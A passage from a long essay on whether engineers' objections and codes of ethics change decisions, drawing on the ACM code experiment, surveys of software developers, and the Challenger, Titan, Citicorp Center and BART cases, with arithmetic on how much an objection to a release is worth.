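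A code that swayed one developer in ten on a given vignette would therefore usually have gone undetected. For the Volkswagen vignette, the professionals' answers are compatible with anything from a 13-point decrease in the share of cheaters to a 24-point increase. McNamara and colleagues tested each vignette separately. Averaging each person's 11 answers could have revealed a general shift of perhaps 8 points, if one person's answers are unrelated to one another. In a team of 20, swaying one engineer in ten would mean two more objectors, which is useful if a single refusal can stop a release.

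The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is therefore too strong. Murphy-Hill's statement in the release that the team was "unable to find any effect" is accurate.

The comparison also made it harder for the code to show an effect, because the other group had just read that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured what ACM's code adds to a general reminder about ethics. Participants read the code once, perhaps for a few minutes, and then reported what they would do in situations that had no consequences for them. They had no manager to face, no colleagues to back them up and no professional society that could expel them. Davis expects a code to work because each engineer can count on the others to follow it, and someone who reads it alone in a questionnaire learns nothing about what the others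 will do. The experiment is decent evidence against the idea that engineers behave badly because they haven't read the code, but it hardly tests the code as an agreement among engineers.

News stories may have had more effect. After the vignettes, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had chosen to write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had (*p* = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resemble well-known cases. But the study did not randomly assign students to hear about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the professionals' answers can't show whether news stories had an effect.

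### Company codes and moral reminders

McNamara and colleagues cite eight earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields. Six found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two found no significant effect. The team modeled its own experiment on one of those two, a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard. The six-to-two count isn't strong evidence, since studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Company codes also have an advantage over ACM's, because employers can dismiss people who break them. Even so, a study by Harrington that McNamara and colleagues cite found that codes did little to stop employees from misusing computers, and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

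Psychologists have tested much simpler reminders of moral rules. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely had students solve number puzzles for money and report their own scores. Among students who could cheat, those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed about one and a half fewer correct answers than those who had recalled ten books. In 2018 a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with several thousand participants. The students who recalled the commandments claimed very slightly more correct answers, a difference well within chance. The failed replication makes it less plausible that a brief reminder of moral rules has a large effect on people who already know them. It doesn't show that professional codes are useless, because it concerns a religious text and petty cheating.

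No one seems to have repeated the experiment with ACM's code on a larger scale. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes of conduct are poorly suited to guiding software engineers, who usually have no training in ethics, and proposes making ethical deliberation part of development work. Testing that proposal properly would require working teams with deadlines and managers. Most of what is known about such teams comes from asking engineers about their experiences.

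### Engineers who objected at work

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, and what they did about it. They collected 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 respondents), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

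Whether engineers' concerns led to changes depended heavily on how much of the business they called into question. One engineer noticed an error in software that simulated construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in serious accidents, so his employer investigated at once and corrected the data. On another job, the same engineer objected to a feature that rounded down GPS coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed adding "maybe" as a third answer for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An interviewee at a payday lender saw no point in objecting, because it would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

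Offering a safer design did not reliably help. An engineer whose boss wanted to track workers through their phones suggested switching the tracking off whenever the workers left the site. The boss agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings but rejected the fix as too much work. An engineer who proposes a sandbox instead of approval prompts could easily be told that it is too much work as well.

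The objectors who succeeded often had a business reason to offer or were hard to replace. A researcher worried about facial identification told his managers that the team was understaffed, and so persuaded them to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. An engineer on hospital software refused to risk patients' lives with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. One developer who had left a project believed that it must have collapsed, since nobody else on it could really write software. Another turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. These outcomes fit the game with twenty engineers, in which refusing benefits an irreplaceable engineer but not most others.

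Several respondents refused without telling anyone. One deliberately built a poor tool for getting around spam filters, and another only pretended to finish a task. Secret refusal may reduce the spam the public receives, but the manager learns nothing about the objection, and no professional code recommends it.

In these accounts, interviewees use codes of ethics mainly by quoting them. One interviewee wanted to stop a job-matching application because it vetted employers badly, and cited the organisation's own code to senior managers. The same interviewee said that a director had responded to an ethics concern by saying that the interviewee's contract ruled out dismissal, but that their career in the aid sector was more or less over. A specific company policy worked better for another respondent, whose employer let anyone decline to work on military software.

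Respondents repeatedly mentioned money as a factor in whether they could object. Those with savings or no dependants found it easier, while those with families or high living costs found it harder. One interviewee pointed out that engineers on American work visas may have to find another job quickly or leave the country. Only one of the 21 interviewees mentioned unionisation, and had tried to organise alone. Some others had started ethics discussion groups with colleagues, but almost nobody described the collective refusal that Davis's argument requires.

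### How many engineers feel unable to intervene

Widder and colleagues say their method can't show how common any concern is. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, tried to reach a broader group by surveying 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Of the 123 who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 75 (61%) felt that their employer valued their opinions on such issues. In the same group, 30 of 121 (25%) could rarely or never intervene, and 31 of 116 (27%) said their views rarely or never influenced the final product. Employers had asked 68 of 181 respondents (38%) to contribute to software that the respondents considered unethical.

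These figures are more encouraging than Widder's interviews, perhaps partly because Olson and colleagues counted any practice potentially harmful to users or society as an ethical issue. By that definition, an engineer who makes a website work with a screen reader has intervened in an ethical issue, even if she had no say in whether the product should exist. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that most engineers are powerless in their daily work.

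The averages also depend on who answered. White men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South each made up about 28% of the sample, and the Black women were more likely to feel valued and able to intervene. Nationality, residence, race and gender overlapped so much that Olson and colleagues could not cleanly separate their effects. A sample with fewer African respondents would probably have produced more negative overall results.

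A survey by researchers in Oslo suggests that many developers would go along with questionable work. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security feature that surveils citizens. Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025) probably describes the same survey, which they conducted among Silicon Valley developers, and adds that developers often face pressure from above. The answer about freedoms is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate developers who would object before giving in from those who see nothing wrong with the feature.

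*Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reports that AI developers' values and ideology differ markedly from the general public's. Developers may therefore not object to things the public would, which weakens the case for relying on their consciences.

### Concerns that teams treat as out of scope

A team can also discourage an objection before anyone formally rejects it. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examines "license to critique", meaning how far team members feel free to raise a concern. Three teams at two technology companies and one group of activists, 16 people in all, played a card game about what could go wrong with various AI products. The researchers then interviewed nearly all of them about how the game compared with ethics discussions in their usual work.

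Company employees described a strong sense of what was "in scope". They could suggest technical fixes to a product, but found it hard to question whether the company should build it. Some engineers dismissed unlikely harms as edge cases that would never happen. When someone raised the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied, in effect, that management had told them to use the models. One woman had learned that people found her too negative, so she saved her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. Another employee would not have raised worker exploitation in front of managers. But members of one team that played with its manager present said they spoke freely.

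With such habits, the team might never treat the approval prompts as an ethical question. The engineer's colleagues might discuss the wording of a warning but treat the agent's access to customers' machines as somebody else's decision. If she is junior, or if the team has an ethics specialist, she may also conclude that it is not her place to raise the matter. Some participants said, however, that a big enough problem becomes a "product question", which suggests that she would do better to describe the intrusion as a product failure than as a breach of ACM's code.

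The interviews covered only a few people, most of them researchers and several in ethics roles. They agreed to spend 90 minutes discussing what might go wrong with AI, while many other teams refused to take part, so ordinary product teams may well be less open.

### What computer science students look for in a job

Students looking for work have not yet learned a company's habits, and they can avoid an employer without resigning. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked six listed priorities in their job search. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Most respondents had applied to at least one of five big technology companies, although all of them attended institutions that taught AI ethics in some form.

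The survey then compared each respondent's stated concerns with the companies they had applied to. Where the two conflicted, it gave examples of the company's conduct and asked the respondent to explain the conflict. Between 50% and 83% of respondents, depending on the issue, were already at least somewhat aware of the examples. Only 55% of those with a conflict said they were now less likely to apply. Others cited salary or prestige, argued that every large company does such things, or said someone else would take the job.

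Students also underestimated how much their peers cared. About 22% felt strong concern about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought this was the prevailing view in their field. For harm to mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. About military use of their work, 30% had at least some concern, while 17% expected it of the field. These gaps matter a great deal for Davis's convention because an engineer who underestimates her colleagues' concern may keep quiet even if most of her team privately agrees with her. A petition or an anonymous poll could easily correct her estimate.

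The questions were about whole companies and issues such as military work and privacy, so the answers don't show what the students would do if an employer asked them to release an unsafe AI agent. Applying for a job is also a small step, and some of the students would presumably turn down an offer.

### Selection and self-report bias

The results of all these surveys depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose 1,000 engineers each raised a concern, and their employers fixed 600 of the problems and dismissed the other 400. If 5% of the engineers whose problems were fixed and 20% of those who were dismissed fill in a questionnaire, the responses will include 30 fixes and 80 dismissals. Dismissals will make up 73% of the responses, although the true figure is 40%.

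Widder's survey was open to self-selection bias. It was advertised on ethics channels, among other places, and an invitation appeared below Widder (2022), *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, an essay on the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow. Engineers who had read to the end of an essay on AI ethics were more likely than most to have a grievance or an opinion on the subject. Olson's paid panel avoids some of this bias, since many people join such panels for the money, but senior engineers are unlikely to answer surveys for about 11 euros an hour. Abdalla and colleagues note that people who complete surveys without a reward tend to be more socially engaged. If so, ethics might rank even lower among computer science students generally than among those who responded to their survey.

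Self-report bias affects the answers themselves. People tend to remember their own conduct favorably, and "I had no power" is a more comfortable explanation for silence than "I didn't much care". An engineer who resigned may believe that the project failed without her, though she was no longer there to see whether it did. The accounts are still useful despite both kinds of bias. An engineer's report that his manager threatened to fire him is good evidence that such threats occur, but weak evidence of how often.

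The job market has also changed. In a 2022 essay, Widder wrote that engineers with unmet concerns could find other work with little or no loss of pay. Four years later, some of the Canadian students wrote that they were desperate for any job in computing. High pay gives engineers the savings to leave, but Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that people who earn seven figures will ignore a lot. These findings are therefore hard to apply to the companies that train the most capable AI models, because pay there is high and none of these studies looked at them specifically.

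### Ignorance or lack of power

The experiment and the surveys suggest that ignorance of the duty is probably not the main obstacle. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment had known that ACM had a code. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, found varying familiarity with AI ethics among 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries. Yet showing developers the code produced no detectable improvement. The engineers who spoke to Widder and colleagues had recognised a problem without needing a code, but most of them lacked a manager's agreement, savings or allies.

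The experiment suggests that some engineers would not do the right thing even if they had the power to. Nobody could punish participants for declining to write the test-evading software, but 40% of the professionals still chose to write it. The students ranked ethics last before they had an employer to obey, although many of them did feel they needed the money. Lack of power seems to be the main obstacle for engineers who already object, and surveys about ethical concerns mostly reach these engineers. Sign-off authority or protection from dismissal would help them more than rereading the code of ethics. But neither would do much where engineers see nothing wrong with the release, and the available studies don't show how large that group is at an AI developer.

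## Accident investigations: Challenger, the Titan submersible and Citicorp Center

Surveys mostly record one side's memory of a dispute. Official investigators of a fatal accident can also question the managers and check their answers against charts, emails and recordings from the time. The inquiries into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose launch some engineers had tried to postpone, and the 2023 implosion of the Titan submersible both examined engineers' objections in detail. The Citicorp Center tower in New York never fell, so it had no comparable inquiry, but it is the best-known case of an engineer whose warning about his own design led to a repair.

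### The evening before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 a joint in Challenger's right booster leaked, and all seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reconstructed the day before the accident almost hour by hour.

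At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers in Utah met to discuss how cold the night would be. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, got a forecast of about 26°F for the planned launch time. He told his colleagues in Utah to involve Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, because he wanted an engineering decision rather than a programme manager's. On a first conference call at 5:45, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, took this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions to look into. Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the concern, but decided not to take it to the shuttle programme's managers outside Marshall.

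The main call began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, explained that cold rubber is stiff and fills a gap slowly, more like a brick than a sponge. The second sealing ring could back up the first for 170 milliseconds after ignition, but it became much less likely to seal over the next 160. If the cold slowed the first ring, gas might still be getting past it when the second ring was no longer reliable.

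Boisjoly's main evidence was a flight in January 1985, the coldest launch until then, with O-rings at 53°F. Gas had blown past the first ring in both boosters and turned the grease behind it "jet black" over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Someone on the call objected that a flight in October 1985 had also leaked soot, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the January flight had leaked much more. When the others asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't.

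Lund then recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled". But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president who signed launch approvals, said he could not recommend a launch, so the engineers' position prevailed for the time being.

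Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk off the line, and Thiokol's people took about 30. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was getting nowhere. Boisjoly recalled that none of the roughly ten engineers in the room spoke for the launch, and that only he and Thompson kept speaking against it. Mason asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to launch. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not.

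At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. McDonald, in Florida, kept arguing. He also cited ice on the launch pad and rough seas in the recovery area, and was told that it wasn't his concern. When Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, they discussed the recovery ships and the ice but not the O-rings. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

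### Who had to prove what

Lund had something close to sign-off authority. In Michael Davis's account, reprinted in *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, Kilminster would sign only if Lund approved, and NASA would launch only if Thiokol approved. Davis adds that Lund should in fairness be judged on what he knew that night. He knew that the worst leak had come on the coldest flight and that Thiokol had tested almost nothing below 40°F, but he did not know that the joint would fail.

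The textbook concludes that Lund let the company's needs control his judgment. His testimony to the Commission suggests a different mistake that is easier to make, which was failing to notice that the burden of proof had been reversed. In earlier reviews, Marshall had always required Thiokol to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol's managers found themselves trying to prove that a booster would fail. Lund said they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work", and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Boisjoly had felt it during the call. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that it would have been impossible to prove that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail.

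The Software Engineering Code's test of a "well-founded belief" in safety would have restored the usual burden of proof, which was to show that the launch was safe. When Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, Lund could have answered that he had no such belief as an engineer or as a manager.

Boisjoly's own view of his role is less heroic than the version taught in many ethics courses, and more useful. He told the Commission that managers have the right to decide after hearing an engineer, and that he had done all he could. Yet he was within reach of the telephone when Reinartz asked for objections, and could have told NASA in one sentence that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected too if he had known how many of the engineers were opposed. Officials have every reason to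 say this after an accident, but Hardy had said before the launch that he would not overrule the contractor.

Boisjoly gave the Commission internal memos that documented the earlier warnings. Colleagues shunned him, and he left Thiokol, lectured on engineering ethics and received a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Thiokol took away much of McDonald's job after he testified, but restored it when members of Congress protested, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint. Unlike most dissenters, McDonald had the backing of people who could hurt the company's contracts.

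### How damage to the seals became normal

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought this made the decision look too much like a choice of money over lives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that over several years managers and engineers had together come to accept damaged O-rings while following NASA's rules. She called this the normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says that what had been anomalous "incrementally became redefined as normal". Poor communication between the layers of NASA, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", made it worse. She later applied the same analysis to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

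Much of the Commission's evidence fits her account. Since 1982, NASA had listed the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could kill the crew. After a flight in 1985 damaged a second ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Managers at the top two levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports about it went to higher levels. The Commission wrote that managers failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk".

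Boisjoly had taken part in this too. The chart he showed that evening came unchanged from a presentation in Washington, where it had helped explain why the shuttle could keep flying. He thought the risk was tolerable within the range of past launch temperatures but not outside it. The distinction was sensible, but to Mulloy it looked like a new rule invented on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule.

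Vaughan explains better than the Commission why the managers found the objection unpersuasive. Her account is weaker on why four of them finished the discussion without polling the engineers, a step in which the wish to satisfy NASA probably mattered. If she is right, an engineer who objects late has to argue against years of approvals, including some that the engineer gave. For the same reason, a team that has shipped a coding agent six times with a few bad sessions in every hundred will find it hard to call the seventh release unsafe.

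### Whether the engineers presented their data badly

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right answer but failed to show it, because no chart plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. They compared only the damaged flights, which left them open to the reply that a warm flight had leaked too.

The flights without damage make the pattern much clearer. By the Commission's count, only 3 of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or above had any damage, whereas all 4 flights at 63°F or below did. If temperature made no difference and the 7 damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that all 4 of the coldest would be among them is

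(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about one in 300. This overstates the evidence a little, because somebody chose the dividing line after looking at the data.

Boisjoly, writing with Wade Robison and two other colleagues in 2002, replied that Tufte had misunderstood the argument. The engineers did not have O-ring temperatures for every flight, and Tufte had mixed them with air temperatures. Their case was also about how cold rubber behaves, not about a trend in past damage, and Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get better data on the rubber's resilience. This is a fair defence, given that the engineers drew their charts in a few hours, some by hand. Still, the soot at 75°F was the objection that most weakened their case, and the undamaged flights were the best answer to it. Marshall's engineers, who were quick to criticise the charts, didn't plot the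 full record either.

A better chart might not have been enough to stop the launch. In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a statistical model to data from the earlier flights and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. A 13% chance of killing seven people is a strong reason to wait for warmer weather. But it also means the launch would probably have succeeded, so even this analysis could not have met the standard of proof that Lund thought he had to meet.

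### Titan: an objection that reached a regulator

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed at a depth of more than 3,300 metres. All five people aboard died, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was the pilot. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the accident was preventable and that one of its main causes was a workplace where the threat of dismissal discouraged people from raising concerns.

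David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan when the engineers were about to hand it over to his department. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 items that needed correction or further attention. He advised against using the vessel until these were resolved, and wanted more hull tests before anyone dived in it. The next day he argued his case in a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded. Rush said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that this approach was now "fundamentally opposite" to the one Rush wanted to take. He added that signing off is "not everybody's job", according to the part of the transcript quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. OceanGate fired Lochridge on 23 January.

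Lochridge then did what the codes ask and, on 6 February, complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation complaints under the Seaman's Protection Act. OceanGate sued him in June, accusing him among other things of giving OSHA confidential information. OSHA's investigator recognised the suit as a warning sign, but he had a backlog and never began the investigation. He had emailed the Coast Guard, which could have examined the submersible itself, but the email did not arrive. Lochridge had not contacted the Coast Guard separately. Worn out by the legal fight, Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December. He later told GeekWire that OSHA had been "handed everything" and "let us down".

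Experts outside the company had also objected. In March 2018 more than 20 people from the submersible industry signed a letter to Rush warning that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. People connected with a committee of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, drafted the letter, but the society's board held that the by-laws did not allow it, and it was never officially sent. Rush saw a copy and telephoned the committee's chairman to complain. An official letter might not have changed his mind either, but a professional society that will not sign its members' warning gives them little of the support that Davis expects engineers to give one another.

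Lochridge inspected a different hull from the one that imploded, so his report did not predict the accident. OceanGate scrapped the first hull after a pilot found a large crack in it in 2019. In 2022, passengers in the second hull heard a loud bang near the end of a dive, and sensor data showed that the hull behaved differently afterwards. OceanGate sent home a contractor who raised this and other concerns. The Coast Guard claims only that intervention in 2018 "may have" led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic trips, which seems about right. OSHA now sends such complaints to a mailbox that Coast Guard staff monitor full-time.

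One objection at OceanGate changed a decision. In spring 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve the first hull for that summer's Titanic dives, because it flexed too much and its sensors were raising alarms. By his account, this forced Rush to schedule more test dives, and the pilot found the crack during these preparations. The Coast Guard credits the refusal with blocking the expedition, though the crack would presumably have made the trip very hard to defend anyway. OceanGate fired the director in July. Before the 2023 season another director of engineering left, and Rush did not fill the post, so he no longer needed anyone's signature. In the game with twenty engineers, sign-off authority worked only while the company couldn't replace the engineer who held it, but Rush was able to operate without a replacement.

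Rush dived in Titan himself, so he presumably believed it was safe. But even an executive who shares the risk needs somebody to check his reasoning.

### Citicorp Center: an engineer who found his own mistake

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower finished in 1977, stands on four tall columns, one under the middle of each side, because a church occupied one corner of the site. William LeMessurier designed its structure. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, Joe Morgenstern's 1995 article in The New Yorker, made the story of its repair famous.

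In Morgenstern's account, a student's question in June 1978 led LeMessurier to reconsider winds that strike the tower at a corner and push on two sides at once. He calculated that they raised the load in some of the steel braces by 40%. A few weeks earlier he had learned that the builders, with his own firm's approval, had bolted the braces instead of welding them as he had planned. The load on the bolted joints rose by 160%, because the building's weight presses each joint together and the bolts carry only the part of the wind's pull that exceeds the weight. For example, if the weight presses with 75 units, increasing the wind's pull from 100 to 140 raises the load on the bolts from 25 to 65.

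Alan Davenport, who had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel, confirmed the danger. LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint would occur about once every 16 years if the machine that damped the building's sway lost power, and about once every 55 years if it kept running. Even with the machine running, the chance of such a storm within ten years was about one in six. LeMessurier told the architect, the insurers and Citicorp's executives, and proposed a repair. From August to October, welders worked at night to fix steel plates over more than 200 joints. City officials knew of the danger and planned for an evacuation.

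Later writers have questioned almost every part of this story:

- Morgenstern relied heavily on LeMessurier's own recollections, and the student remained anonymous for years. Diane Hartley, who studied engineering at Princeton, had raised the question of corner winds in her thesis. Lee DeCarolis, an architecture student, later came forward as the caller.
- Eugene Kremer, an architect, asked in 2002 whether the case deserved its place in ethics courses. The office workers and neighbours heard only reassurance, although a hurricane threatened the city in September, and other engineers learned nothing from the mistake for 17 years. NSPE's code also requires engineers to be truthful in public statements.
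- In 2019 Sejun Park, Dat Duthinh and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology modelled a tower of this shape with modern methods. They found that corner winds were not the greater threat after all.

The reanalysis raises the possibility that LeMessurier's warning, which is widely admired in engineering ethics, was largely a false alarm. It does not settle whether the joints were strong enough, because the change from welds to bolts was a weakness in any wind. LeMessurier also had to decide using the calculations available to him in 1978, as Lund did in 1986.

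### What turned an objection into a decision

| Case | Who could stop the project | The objector's evidence | Outside support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Lund, in effect | Two flights, a physical argument, few cold tests | None before the launch | A halt, reversed the same evening |
| Lochridge, 2018 | Rush | Written inspection report, no full test of the hull | Industry experts; a complaint that OSHA never investigated | Dismissal |
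| OceanGate's director of engineering, 2019 | The director, until Rush replaced him | Sensor alarms, excessive flexing | Little | More tests, then dismissal |
| LeMessurier, 1978 | Citicorp and the city | His own calculations, wind-tunnel results | Davenport, other engineers, city officials | Repair |

Strong evidence helped LeMessurier, but it doesn't explain why some dissents succeeded and others failed. OceanGate's director of engineering had much the same kind of evidence as Boisjoly, an early warning sign that nobody could turn into a probability. But he also had leverage, because Rush wanted his signature. Thiokol's engineers had similar leverage through Lund's signature for about two hours, and lost it when the managers took over the discussion.

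LeMessurier is the exception, since he had no power to order a repair. He was the designer, so nobody could easily dismiss his doubts as a lack of ambition or expertise. He also asked for something his listeners could accept. Citicorp could keep its building open and fix it for a few million dollars, and it would have faced ruinous claims if it had ignored its own engineer's written warning and the building had collapsed. Lochridge was asking Rush to give up, or at least postpone, the idea on which Rush had founded his business. Widder and colleagues found the same pattern among software engineers.

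Four objections are too few to establish any of this. They are also famous for their outcomes, and that distorts what they can teach.

### Warnings that nobody looks for

After a disaster, investigators search the files for warnings and usually find some. Nobody holds hearings about a safe launch, so nobody learns how many engineers opposed it. If engineers warn about most launches, the fact that someone warned before a disaster is weak evidence that warnings predict disasters.

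In a hypothetical example, a company makes 1,000 releases, and 10 of them fail badly. Its engineers objected to 8 of those 10 and to 198 of the 990 that turned out safe, but the company overruled every objection.

| | Failed | Safe | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers objected | 8 | 198 | 206 | 3.9% |
| Nobody objected | 2 | 792 | 794 | 0.25% |
| All releases | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

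An inquiry that studies only the failures will report that the company ignored its engineers in 80% of them, which sounds damning. The managers remember that no failure followed 198 of the 206 objections, or 96%, and they think of the engineers as alarmists. Both figures are correct, but an objection is still a useful warning, because a release with one is about 15 times as likely to fail as a release without one.

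If engineers had also objected to 80% of the safe releases, a release with an objection would fail 1% of the time, like any other. The value of an objection therefore depends most on how often engineers object to safe releases, which accident reports cannot show. The Challenger inquiry comes closest because it had records of 24 earlier flights. As far as the testimony shows, Thiokol had not recommended against launching any of those on the eve of the launch, so its objection on 27 January was unusual and should have carried more weight.

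### What to do with objections that are mostly wrong

If the company cancelled every release that an engineer opposed, it would prevent 8 failures and lose 198 safe releases, or about 25 for each failure prevented. That might be right for a crewed rocket, but few software companies would accept it. Ignoring every objection would leave the company without its best warning of failure.

Checking a release costs much less than cancelling it. Thiokol, for example, first suggested only that the launch wait until the afternoon. If a check finds half of the real faults in time, checking a release that somebody has opposed has about a 1.9% chance of preventing a failure, so it is worth doing if a failure would cost more than about 52 times as much as the check. Without an objection, the failure would have to cost about 794 times as much. For the coding agent with its approval prompts off, the check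 might be a week of trials in a sandbox, and one intrusion into a hospital's network could easily cost more than 52 times as much.

Checking also helps separate objections to bad releases from the rest. Suppose independent reviewers look at all 206 objections and uphold 7 of the 8 that concern bad releases, but only 20 of the other 198. Releases with an upheld objection then have a 26% chance of failing, compared with about 0.6% for those whose objections were rejected, and 27 is few enough for the company to hold back. The reviewers must not be the people who want to ship, and they must ask whether the release is safe enough, not whether the objector has proved that it will fail. The four Thiokol managers who reviewed the engineers' objection met neither condition.

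The company also has to tolerate the 198 false alarms. Suppose it fires a few objectors, and the remaining engineers become more cautious, objecting to only 2 of the 10 bad releases and 20 of the 990 safe ones. The releases that nobody opposes now fail 0.8% of the time, more than three times as often as before. Yet a manager might well conclude that the firings improved the engineers' judgment, because 9% of their objections now precede a failure, up from 3.9%. By 2023 Rush had few experienced engineers left to object, and he may have taken the lack of objections as a good sign.

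## Accident investigations of automated systems: BART, Uber and the Boeing 737 MAX

Staff at an AI developer are more likely to argue about how much a machine should do alone and who should watch it than about materials, as Thiokol's engineers and managers did over rubber and Lochridge and Rush did over carbon fibre. Automation and human oversight were central to three well-documented cases: a commuter train that ran past the end of its line in California in 1972, a test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. For each case, the main questions are whether anyone knew of the danger, whether they told somebody who could act, and whether a code of ethics would have added anything.

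### BART: three engineers and an automatic train

The planners of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, wanted trains to run at up to 80 mph and only 90 seconds apart. An automatic control system would set each train's speed and stop it at stations, with one employee in the cab as a backup. Hickman (1994), in *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART*, notes that Westinghouse, the lowest bidder, won the contract for this system with a design that had no prototype. A consortium of engineering firms supervised the contractors, and BART had very few engineers of its own to supervise the consortium.

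*Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, by the engineer Stephen Unger, describes three BART employees who thought the work was going badly. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, wrote critical memos from April 1969 onwards, and in one report he predicted that failures in the finished system would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer, also wrote memos, and his superiors warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer, thought the supervision of testing was unprofessional and the announced opening dates were unrealistic.

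In November 1971 the three engineers went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a BART board member, who later took the matter to the press. The board heard the criticisms in February 1972 and voted ten to two to back management. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. In early March they told the three to resign or be fired. The engineers refused, and BART fired them without giving written reasons.

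BART opened its first line on 11 September 1972. On 2 October, a train approaching Fremont, at the end of the line, received a command to speed up when it should have slowed down. It overran the station and hit a sandpile that BART had put there for such an event, injuring a few passengers. Two accounts trace the wrong command to a single faulty part but disagree about which one. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, blames a crystal oscillator, while Unger's encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* blames a short circuit in a transistor.

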